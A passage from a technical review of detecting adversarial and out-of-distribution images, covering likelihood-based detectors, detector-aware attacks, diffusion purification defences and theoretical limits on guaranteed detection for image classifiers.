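*EigenScore*, *DUO* and *The Signal in the Noise* report no tests on adversarial examples. *EigenScore* and *DUO* use images from other datasets as OOD inputs, apart from the robot recordings in *DUO*. Bomatter and colleagues come closest with their corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, which include several kinds of noise. Their test detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 0.91 and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, with 1.00. That noise is random, whereas an attacker chooses each change for its effect on the classifier and can keep it much fainter.

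## Do generative detectors catch adversarial examples?

Adversarial changes disturb the fine detail of a picture but leave the object in it intact. Since fine detail dominates the likelihood, a generative detector might detect these changes even though it misses unfamiliar objects. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution, and that classifiers get them wrong for this reason.

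A PixelCNN trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images assigned systematically lower likelihoods to test images altered by several attacks than to the originals, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier they targeted. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The classifier was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and it labelled 92% of the unaltered test images correctly.

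The likely reason is that the changes break the correlation between neighbouring pixels. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 64 levels, so independent changes of 8 levels add only 1.6% to the variance. But the same changes lower the log-density by about 1,200 nats, or 0.57 bits per dimension, in the Gaussian model of 1,536 pixel pairs with a correlation of 0.99.

As with the faint noise added to SVHN, the entropy of random noise sets a minimum on the average number of bits any model needs to encode the noisy images. For uniformly random whole-number changes between −8 and 8, that minimum is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits per value, apart from a small effect at pure black and white. A good PixelCNN needs only about 3 bits per value for clean images.

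Song and colleagues found that random noise lowered the likelihood, but the ResNet still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly. With the same limit of 8 levels, the fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy to 15%, and a version that takes many small steps reduced it to 0%. Low likelihood therefore isn't enough to make a classifier fail. The detector responds to disturbed detail whether or not the classifier mislabels the image.

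### The permutation test

To turn a likelihood into a decision, Song and colleagues rank the new image among the training images. If T of the N training images have a probability no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If the new image came from the same distribution as the training images, every rank would be equally likely, and a p-value of 0.01 or less would occur about 1% of the time. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an image less probable than all of them gets a p-value of 0.00002.

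This reasoning treats the new image as interchangeable with the training images, but the model was fitted only to the training images and tends to give them slightly better scores. The resulting bias seems small here, since the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

A bigger problem is that the test is one-sided. An image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1, the least suspicious value. Song and colleagues remark that PixelCNN detects changes that lower the probability more easily than changes that raise it. House numbers from SVHN would pass this test for the same reason, and so would an adversarial example designed to keep its likelihood high.

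### When the attacker knows the detector

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested that possibility. Their PixelCNN averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. They set the threshold at 4.68, which flagged 1% of ordinary images. They again allowed changes of up to 8 levels.

| What the attacker knew | Adversarial examples detected |
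|---|---|
| The classifier only | 99.7% |
| The classifier and the PixelCNN | 0% |

An attacker who starts with an image of average likelihood can lower its log-likelihood by 1.66 bits per dimension, or about 5,100 bits in total, before it reaches the threshold and the detector flags it. The detector-aware attacks didn't need this margin, because their images had higher likelihoods than the originals.

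This is possible because a limit of 8 levels allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around a single photograph. Most of them look noisy and have low likelihoods. But photographs already contain some noise, so slightly smoother versions within the limit have higher likelihoods than the original. The attacker needs to find only one candidate that has a high likelihood and is misclassified.

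Song and colleagues had expected such images to be hard to find because the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, so the changes that raise the likelihood should have little correlation with the changes that cause errors. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a low correlation helps the attacker. A change halfway between two perpendicular directions moves 71% as far along each as a change of the same size in that direction alone. The detector would be safe only if every change that fooled the classifier also lowered the likelihood. The random-noise result is no evidence of this, since noise lowered the likelihood but did little to the classifier.

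### Do adversarial examples lie in low-density regions?

Ordinary adversarial examples have low density under a PixelCNN, but the ones that Uesato and colleagues made with knowledge of the PixelCNN do not. Low density is therefore better understood as a side effect of attacks that ignore density than as a general property of adversarial examples. Most small changes to a photograph make it noisier, which lowers its density.

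Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reached a similar conclusion with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns random codes into images. They tested Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with a close match that the GAN can produce and then classifies the replacement. On MNIST, they found adversarial examples among the images the GAN can produce. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged. The actual defence finds only approximate matches, which disrupted this attack, but a different attack still succeeded 45% of the time.

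Both results concern the density a model assigns to images. The true distribution might still give all of these adversarial examples a density of zero, as it might for house numbers. That would be a reason to look for better models, but a detector can only use the density its model has learned.

### Two attacks on the same model

Attacks designed with the detector in mind can also produce different results from each other. Fetaya and colleagues attacked two versions of the Glow classifier from their blending experiments, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows the model's gradients, and the boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the classifier, escaped the detector and stayed within a distance limit. It shows a range where the results for the two versions differ.

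| Dataset | Attack | Attacker knew the classifier only | Attacker also knew the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector stopped at least 94% of detector-aware Carlini–Wagner attempts, but the boundary attack beat it every time. Testing with Carlini–Wagner alone would therefore overstate the detector's robustness. The boundary attack succeeded even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of clean test images and the distance limit was equivalent to an average change of only about 0.6 levels per pixel value.

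Fetaya and colleagues link this to their blending results. The boundary attack has to pass through images that lie between two classes. The detector accepts such images on CIFAR-10, so it does not block the attack. It rejects them on MNIST, where the detector-aware version of the attack failed completely.

The attack's 0% success rate on MNIST doesn't show that the detector is secure, because the same attack succeeded 36% to 43% of the time when it ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it, so the 0% must reflect a search that got stuck and missed existing adversarial examples. The detector therefore worked only partly on MNIST, even with a distance limit that allowed much larger changes than on CIFAR-10.

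Uesato and colleagues give a general way to describe this problem. A defence's true adversarial risk is its average loss when every input is changed in the worst permitted way. An evaluation measures the loss under one particular attack, which can only be lower or equal:

obscurity = true adversarial risk − measured risk

High accuracy under attack can mean that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack is bad at finding them. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, although one successful attack is enough to refute it, as Athalye and colleagues point out. They recommend designing the attack after the defence is complete, using everything the attacker would know, and counting the defence as failing on an image if any of several attacks succeeds. They also list signs that an attack has missed adversarial examples, such as an attack with less access to the model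 doing better than one with more.

### A later claim of detection

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, report much better detection than likelihood gives. Their score uses a flow f, which is exactly invertible only in theory. In practice, computers round numbers, and the rounding errors grow where the flow stretches space steeply. They expect steep stretching just outside the region where ID images lie, so they measure how far an image has moved after a round trip:

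s(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖

The full method also shifts the noise before mapping it back to an image. The shift is larger when the noise vector's length is far from its typical value of √3072, so atypical images have a larger reconstruction error.

The adversarial examples are CIFAR-10 photographs altered with projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel value by at most 2 or 8 levels, or with one of two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. One version looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the other also makes the classifier assign high confidence to the wrong class. The table gives AUROCs for scores based on the same Glow model.

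| Score | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 8 levels | Carlini–Wagner, smallest change | Carlini–Wagner, confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood corrected for complexity | 0.607 | 0.988 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| Typicality of the noise vector | 0.752 | 0.990 | 0.511 | 0.542 |
| Round-trip error | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Round-trip error with penalty | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.952 |

The top two rows show that the high detection rates for ordinary adversarial examples depend on the attack. Changes of 8 levels are easy to detect, but the scores are close to chance against the Carlini–Wagner attack, even when the attacker did not try to evade them. This attack minimises the total change, so it leaves much less of a trace in the fine detail.

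The round-trip error detects common attacks well, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00 across all columns. But these attacks targeted only the classifier, as did those the PixelCNN caught 99.7% of the time, so the results don't show how the score would do against an attacker who knows about it. Osada and colleagues leave adversarial examples inside the region of ID images out of scope, and accept that their method would struggle if an adaptive attack could also make such examples typical in the noise space.

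### Removing the perturbation

*PixelDefend* proposes a repair method as well as a detector. The repair method, which gives the paper its name, tries to change a suspicious image so that an ordinary classifier can label it correctly. Ideally, it would find the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. That search is too hard to do exactly, so the method goes through the pixel values in order and sets each to the most probable value allowed, given the ones before it.

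For CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 levels. A smaller range may not remove the attack, while a very large one would turn every input into the same most probable image. At 16 levels, the ResNet's accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. Its accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which made changes of up to 8 levels, rose from 0% to 46%.

They also tried to attack the repair step and the classifier together, but the repair step involves such a long chain of computations that the gradients the attack relied on vanished. The attack produced 100 images in about ten hours of computing, and none of them fooled the system. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find, but published their code and invited others to try.

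Athalye and colleagues soon reduced the accuracy from 46% to 9% with the same limit on changes, by replacing the vanishing gradients with an approximation. Uesato and colleagues used a search that needs no gradients and reduced the accuracy of their own version from 75% to 10%. In both cases, adversarial examples existed that the original attack had failed to find. Athalye and colleagues add that making an attack take ten times as long doesn't make a defence more robust.

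### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models revived the idea of repairing images. DiffPure (2022) adds Gaussian noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model trained on clean images. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial change, and the denoiser to restore a natural image. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain that too little noise leaves the adversarial change intact, while too much erases the image's content.

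A short calculation shows how hard this compromise is. Suppose the noisy image is √(1 − v) times the input plus noise of variance v, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. An observer who knew both the clean image and the attacked one could tell which of them lay behind the noisy version with accuracy

Φ(√(1 − v) · ‖δ‖ / (2√v))

where δ is the adversarial change and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If every value changes by 8 levels, ‖δ‖ is about 3.5. Lee and Kim tested noise variances from 0.012 to 0.606, and accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased. Even at 0.606, the observer would be right 92% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. So the noise doesn't erase the change. The defence works only if the denoiser ignores it, and the denoiser is itself a neural network that an attacker can exploit.

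Lee and Kim found that earlier tests had poorly approximated the gradients through the denoising steps. With better approximations, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from 74% to 47%, and the accuracy of GDMP, a related method that uses the input to guide the denoising, fell from 76% to 24%. The earlier tests of GDMP had treated the purifier as if it barely changed the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this approximation fits simple filters and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image nearly unchanged, but not diffusion purifiers, which alter its structure considerably.

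Randomness caused a further error. A diffusion purifier draws new noise each time, so the same image may be classified correctly once and wrongly the next. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a single purification understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit an image. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of fooling the classifier, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote over ten purifications would fail only about once in 7,000 times, so voting seems like a natural remedy.

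Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, tested both settings after correcting further errors in how previous attacks computed gradients. They also re-tested MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its original evaluation had left out the input's effect on that guidance. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8 levels.

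| Method | Accuracy in earlier tests | Later accuracy, one purification | Later accuracy, all repeats correct | Later accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | – | – |
| DiffPure | 74% | 47% | 17% | 39% |
| GDMP | 76% | 24% | 7% | 17% |
| MimicDiffusion | 93% | – | 3% | 26% |

(The last two columns come from Kassis and colleagues, who used 10 purifications per image for DiffPure and GDMP and 128 for MimicDiffusion. A dash means no comparable result.)

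Voting helped, but most of the accuracy was still lost. Kassis and colleagues then tried smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together. They limited these changes with a measure of how similar two images look to people, not a fixed bound on each pixel value, so the results aren't directly comparable with those above. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 3% with a majority vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, neither DiffPure nor GDMP exceeded 0.4%.

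Smooth changes probably survive purification because they resemble the variation in ordinary photographs. In the two-pixel Gaussian, moving both pixels in the same direction lowers the log-density about 200 times less than moving them in opposite directions. A likelihood detector should therefore have trouble detecting such changes too, although Kassis and colleagues tested only purifiers.

### Where purification stands in 2026

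Attacking these defences properly takes a lot of computing. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports using two high-end graphics processors for two days to attack a weaker diffusion purifier with nine denoising steps. The attack reduced the purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. The computing required helps to explain why weak tests persisted for so long. *ADBM* (2024) also calls the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient, and proposes its own purifier.

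It is also doubtful that purification removes the adversarial change at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker access to the random draws and concludes that the defence relies mainly on randomness to avoid effective attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers smooth or redirect changes in many parts of an image and restore the original response in fewer.

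The best recent results come from methods that adjust the image step by step. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, add a little noise to one copy of the image and more to another, and denoise both. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate that keeps detail, and the other gives a coarse estimate that keeps mainly the overall structure. Each step moves the image towards

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

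With γ = 1, the target is the fine estimate alone, and with γ above 1, it exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, the method kept 88% accuracy in the main test, compared with 51% for DiffPure. Most of this advantage doesn't seem to come from combining the two estimates. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 85.9% with γ = 1 and 87.0% with γ = 1.5, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

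The main test used a one-step approximation of the gradients. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the full purification process on 128 images, the basic method's accuracy fell to 71%, while a version with an added model of adversarial changes kept 87.5%. This version also kept 90% accuracy under the smooth changes from *DiffBreak*, which reduced standard diffusion purification to 0%. That test used only 64 images, but the standard error is about 4 percentage points, far too small for chance to explain the difference from 0%.

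However, the additional model learns from examples of attacks, so its protection may depend on how closely a new attack resembles them. The basic method's performance also depends on the type of attack. Without an extra term that keeps the fine and coarse estimates consistent, it kept only 69% accuracy when the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each value. Wesego and Rooshenas advise choosing the settings for each type of attack, but a defender may not know the type in advance. Their own attacks are the only test so far, and DiffPure and MimicDiffusion also had high accuracy at that stage.

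## Can any detector be guaranteed to catch such inputs?

A detector that withstands every published attack may still fail against a new one, so only a proof could guarantee that it catches near-OOD images or adversarial examples. Such a proof needs assumptions about which inputs can occur. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that without such assumptions, every detector does no better than chance against some OOD distribution.

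### Every score has a blind spot

Their detector computes a number φ(x) from each image and decides from that number alone whether to flag it. The score may use perfect knowledge of the ID distribution P, so estimation error plays no part. The proof constructs an OOD distribution Q in two steps:

1. Give the scores the same distribution under Q as under P.
2. Among images that share a score, make some more common than under P and others less common.

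Q now differs from P, but any threshold flags the same share of images from each. The detection rate always equals the false positive rate, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The proof assumes only that different images share a score often enough for the second step to change something. It would not apply to a score that gave every image its own number, but it would still apply to a detector built on that score. The detector's decision to flag or accept is itself a score with two values, each shared by a great many images.

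Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. The score is the log-density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. To make OOD data, they draw points from the Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. This leaves half the plane empty, which would be obvious in a plot, but every point stays the same distance from the centre, so its score is unchanged. The typicality test fails too, because it also uses only the log-density. In their version of the proposition, Jaziri and colleagues construct two different OOD distributions with the same scores as P, so the score can't distinguish those two from each other either.

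The proposition shows that each score has a blind spot, an OOD distribution it misses, but not that all scores share one. For a detector fitted to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is nearly a blind spot for PixelCNN++ likelihoods, but not for EigenScore or DUO. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that developers must specify which OOD distributions matter before they can say one score is better than another.

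Developers might hope to learn this from the unlabelled images that a deployed system receives. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on that approach by comparing two situations. In one, the ID images have changed slightly and their scores have drifted upwards, but there are no OOD inputs. In the other, the ID images are as before, but a fraction π of inputs are OOD, with scores like those of the most unusual α of ID images. The scores have exactly the same distribution in both situations, so any procedure without labels chooses its threshold in the same way in both. If it keeps the false positive rate at α in the first situation, then in the second it catches at most a share

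κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the OOD inputs. For α = 5% and π = 10%, this is 34%. A developer who knew that the second situation held could catch all of them at the same false positive rate.

### Restrictions that make detection learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm trained only on ID data can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. The obstacle is overlap between the two distributions, where the right decision can depend on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose an image is ten times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one. The detector should accept the image if OOD inputs make up 1% of the total, but flag it if they make up half. ID training images contain no information about that proportion.

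Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for many sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexibly a set of detectors can divide up inputs, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite one normally makes a problem learnable. They conjectured that a finite VC dimension would also be enough for detection whenever the set contains a perfect detector for every allowed pair of distributions.

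Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove the conjecture with a set of detectors whose VC dimension is 1. They also show that without further assumptions no algorithm works, however flexible its detectors and however long it collects data. Infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions fit any finite training set, and some of these pairs put OOD inputs extremely close to the training images. An algorithm that guards against all these pairs has to flag nearly everything it hasn't seen, including new ID images. If a fraction π of inputs are OOD, no algorithm has an expected error rate below π(1 − π) on every pair. For π = 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

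Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions one at a time. They distinguish detection that is learnable with enough data, where the amount needed may depend on the unknown distribution, from detection that is learnable with a number of samples fixed in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable with enough data | Learnable with a fixed number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions don't overlap | No | No |
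| The regions are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex and the ID data have a density | Yes | No |

(The answers for convex regions apply in two or more dimensions.)

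If the regions are more than a distance τ apart, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training image. It will never accept an OOD input, and its false positive rate falls as training images fill the ID region, but filling that region can take far too many images. If the ID images were spread evenly through a ball of radius 2τ in 3,072 dimensions, each training image would cover at most 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, and covering half would take more than 10⁹²⁴ images. In 20 dimensions, about half a million might be enough, so the guarantee is useful only if images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

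The smoothness assumption is the most relevant to near-OOD images, because it allows the ID and OOD regions to be arbitrarily close. It limits how fast the density p can change:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖^γ

With no overlap, p is zero wherever OOD images lie, so it must also be low close to them. An algorithm can then estimate the density and accept only inputs whose estimated density is high enough. This is essentially Bishop's rule of rejecting low-density inputs, with a guarantee added. But the algorithm must be given C and γ in advance, and its density estimate must be accurate in OOD regions too. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood training doesn't ensure this accuracy.

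A set of in-distribution (ID) images is convex if any blend of two images in it is also ID. Photographs don't satisfy this, since an equal blend of a ship photo and a frog photo is not an ordinary photograph.

Fang and colleagues also find that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, ruling out overlap is enough exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so a guarantee that depends on seeing most of the possible ID images has no practical use.

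A more realistic case has only a few possible ID distributions, such as the standard datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector comes close to the best possible performance on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues argue that detection is learnable in principle when OOD images differ clearly from the ID ones in both subject and style, as far-OOD inputs do, but they don't expect any algorithm to work universally.

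### Density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even with the exact in-distribution density, low density would not reliably identify anomalies, because an input's density depends on the coordinates used to describe it.

Take a quantity x between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. If someone records z = f(x) instead, for an increasing function f, no information is lost, but the density becomes

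p(z) = p(x) / f′(x)

The table gives the density of the same two inputs in three coordinates.

| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.6 |

A detector that flags low densities would rate x = 0.1 as the more unusual input in the first row and x = 0.9 in the last. In the middle row it can't distinguish them. There the transformation is x², which is this distribution's cumulative distribution function. Any continuous one-dimensional distribution becomes uniform when transformed by its own cumulative distribution function, and a similar method works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time. Every input then has the same density in the new coordinates, so neither likelihood nor typicality can distinguish one input from another.

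Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results for densities that are positive everywhere. Stretching a single coordinate can give the inputs almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, a continuous, invertible map can also swap the densities of an ordinary input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For example, two flows can both map ID images to Gaussian noise but place different images near the centre.

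Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should reach the same decision about an image however a computer stores it. Density fails this requirement even under ordinary changes of format. For example, software often converts pixel values to light intensities by raising them to a power of about 2.2. If one image's pixel values are all half of another's, this conversion raises the darker image's log-density by 1.2 bits per dimension relative to the brighter one's. That is more than the 1.07-bit gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 that started this discussion.

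One example in the paper uses single pixels. Nearly all are close to black, spread over about a thousand units of colour volume, and roughly one in a thousand is white, confined to a single unit. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the two densities are equal only if the share is 1/1001.) White pixels stand out, yet they have the same density as the black ones. The pixels with the lowest density are a particular dark grey that hardly anyone would notice.

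Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that a change of coordinates can't turn zero density into positive density, so the argument doesn't apply if CIFAR-10 and SVHN never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding any Gaussian noise to either dataset makes them overlap, and they doubt that the regions were ever completely separate. Their construction also doesn't apply directly to models such as PixelCNN, which assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values. Relabelling the images doesn't change those probabilities, although the choice of which shades to treat as the same value still affects them.

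The ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. But computing it requires a guess at the OOD density q. Using p alone is equivalent to assuming that q is flat, and a density that is flat in pixel values isn't flat in light intensities. So whoever chooses the coordinates also chooses an assumption about OOD inputs, usually without noticing.

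### A nearly perfect model with undetectable errors

For adversarial examples, Fetaya and colleagues construct a case in which a generative classifier is almost exactly right about the data and still fails on about half the inputs. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over points whose distance from the centre is between a and b. Two equally common classes, A and B, have the true distributions

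p(x | A) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1.1)

p(x | B) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3)

Take 3,072 dimensions, λ₁ = 10⁻⁵⁰ and λ₂ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Practically all of class A then lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and practically all of class B lies much further out. The model has class B exactly right. For class A it makes one simplification, spreading the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1:

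q(x | A) = U(0, 1.1)

The larger ball has 1.1³⁰⁷² times the volume of the unit ball, or about 10¹²⁷. The model therefore gives the unit ball a 10⁻¹²⁷ share of class A, when the true share is 10⁻⁵⁰. Both shares are so small that the model remains very close to the true distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most about 10⁻⁵⁰ nats in one direction and 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ in the other. With 50,000 training images, the chance that any falls inside the unit ball is below 10⁻⁴⁵, so no realistic test set would reveal the error.

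Inside the unit ball, however, the model gets the class wrong. Measured against the volume of that ball, the densities are as follows.

| | Class A | Class B | More likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | A, by 10⁵⁰ to 1 |
| Model | 10⁻¹²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | B, by 10²⁷ to 1 |

An attacker takes a correctly classified input from class A and moves it towards the centre by at most 0.1, which is small compared with the distance of about 1.6 between two typical class A inputs. The input crosses into the unit ball, where its true class is still A but the model is almost certain that it is B. The attack works on practically every class A input, and class A makes up half of all inputs.

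A likelihood threshold does not help either, because the move raises the model's density by a factor of about 10²⁷, or about 62 nats, above that of any ordinary input. A detector that also flagged unusually high densities would catch these examples. But with λ₂ = 10⁻¹²⁵, the model would still classify the input as B with 99% confidence, and the log-density would rise by only about 5 nats. That rise would stand out here only because the density is constant within each class. Under the CIFAR-10 model of Fetaya and colleagues, by contrast, the log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs vary by roughly a thousand nats.

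Fetaya and colleagues prove the general version for any required closeness of the model, any permitted move and any level of confidence, provided the dimension is high enough. The result rules out a guarantee based only on how close a model is to the data distribution. It doesn't show that every close model fails, since the true distribution classifies the attacked inputs correctly. A detector that measured distance from the centre would also catch these inputs. They leave open whether the weakness comes from the model or from the geometry of the data.

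### From robust detection to robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that detecting an adversarial example is at most somewhat easier than classifying it correctly, because any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

Consider a classifier that can also reject an input, such as an ordinary classifier behind a generative detector. The system is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects it or gives it the right label. Tramèr builds a classifier without a reject option that is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, it works as follows:

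1. Run the original system on x̂. If the system gives a label, use it.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the system is robust. The search will always find an image, because x itself is in range and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so the system must have labelled it correctly. The argument holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

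The resulting classifier may be far too slow to run. If ε is 8 levels, the search covers changes of up to 4 levels, which allows nine settings for each pixel value and about 10²⁹³¹ images. There is no known shortcut for this search with neural networks. A robust detector therefore doesn't immediately provide a practical robust classifier, and proofs that robust classification is computationally hard don't show that robust detection is too. However, limits that apply to all classifiers, however slow, also constrain detectors. If no classifier can be robust at a distance ε with a given amount of training data, no detector can be robust at 2ε with that data.

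Tramèr also proves a converse, that any classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it, although this may reject many clean images. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in distance.

The reduction is mainly useful for checking whether a claimed result is plausible. Suppose that a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and catches 99.7% of all attacks of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, and that its classifier is 92% accurate. Even if no two of these errors fall on the same image, the system is robust on at least 90.7% of images. The reduction then yields a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4 levels, when the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. This gap should have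 raised doubts about likelihood detectors with such figures even before detector-aware attacks defeated them.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. One detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy at a total change of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier achieved 30%. Such a claim could be correct, since nobody has proved that unlimited computing time during classification wouldn't help, but Tramèr knows of no way to use it to do this. For defences with mathematically proven robustness, the results closely match the reduction, with 39% for a classifier at 4 levels and 37% for a detector at 8.

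### How well do the assumptions fit real images?

The annulus example depends on data that fill a shell in all 3,072 dimensions, where a small step inwards reaches a region with 10¹²⁷ times less volume. Photographs probably occupy a much smaller part of pixel space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated on small subsets of the input space, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees that one exists. It also constructs a provably robust classifier for data near low-dimensional linear subspaces, but notes that real datasets may not have this structure.

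The usual evidence that robust classification of photographs is possible is that small changes to the pixels don't make people mistake a dog for a truck. If so, Tramèr's converse implies that a robust detector for such changes also exists, at least with unlimited computing time. The theorems don't rule out such a detector, but they show that developers can't derive its robustness from a good likelihood or from ID training images alone.

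For semantically near images, the assumption that ID and OOD images never overlap is doubtful. Benchmark builders have removed the obvious overlaps, but some 32 × 32 pixel images are probably still ambiguous even to people. Perfect detection may therefore be impossible on such benchmarks, but an AUROC well above the 0.88 of EigenScore and DUO may still be possible.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because benchmark distributions have favourable properties and the test images are average rather than worst cases. A worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee, but a detector can still be useful if the OOD inputs it receives in practice are far from the inputs it misses. That is a reasonable hope when the inputs come from a camera pointed at something unexpected, but much less reasonable when an attacker can study the detector and choose the worst case.

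## Do detectors built on learned features or robust training do better?

The worst-case theorems apply to every detector, but the tendency to follow low-level statistics may be specific to detectors that model pixels. Feature-based detectors instead use a trained network called an encoder to turn each image x into a vector of features z = φ(x), typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and compute the score from z. The encoder is either a classifier without its last layer or a large model pretrained on images from elsewhere.

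Some scores need only the classifier's output. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the most likely label, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. Other scores measure how far z is from the vectors of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance compares z with the average vector μ_c of each class c:

s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ is the within-class covariance of the features, so a deviation counts for more in directions where ID images of the same class vary little. A label-free version uses a single mean and covariance for all ID images. It ranks images exactly as a Gaussian log-density would, so it is a generative model of the features.

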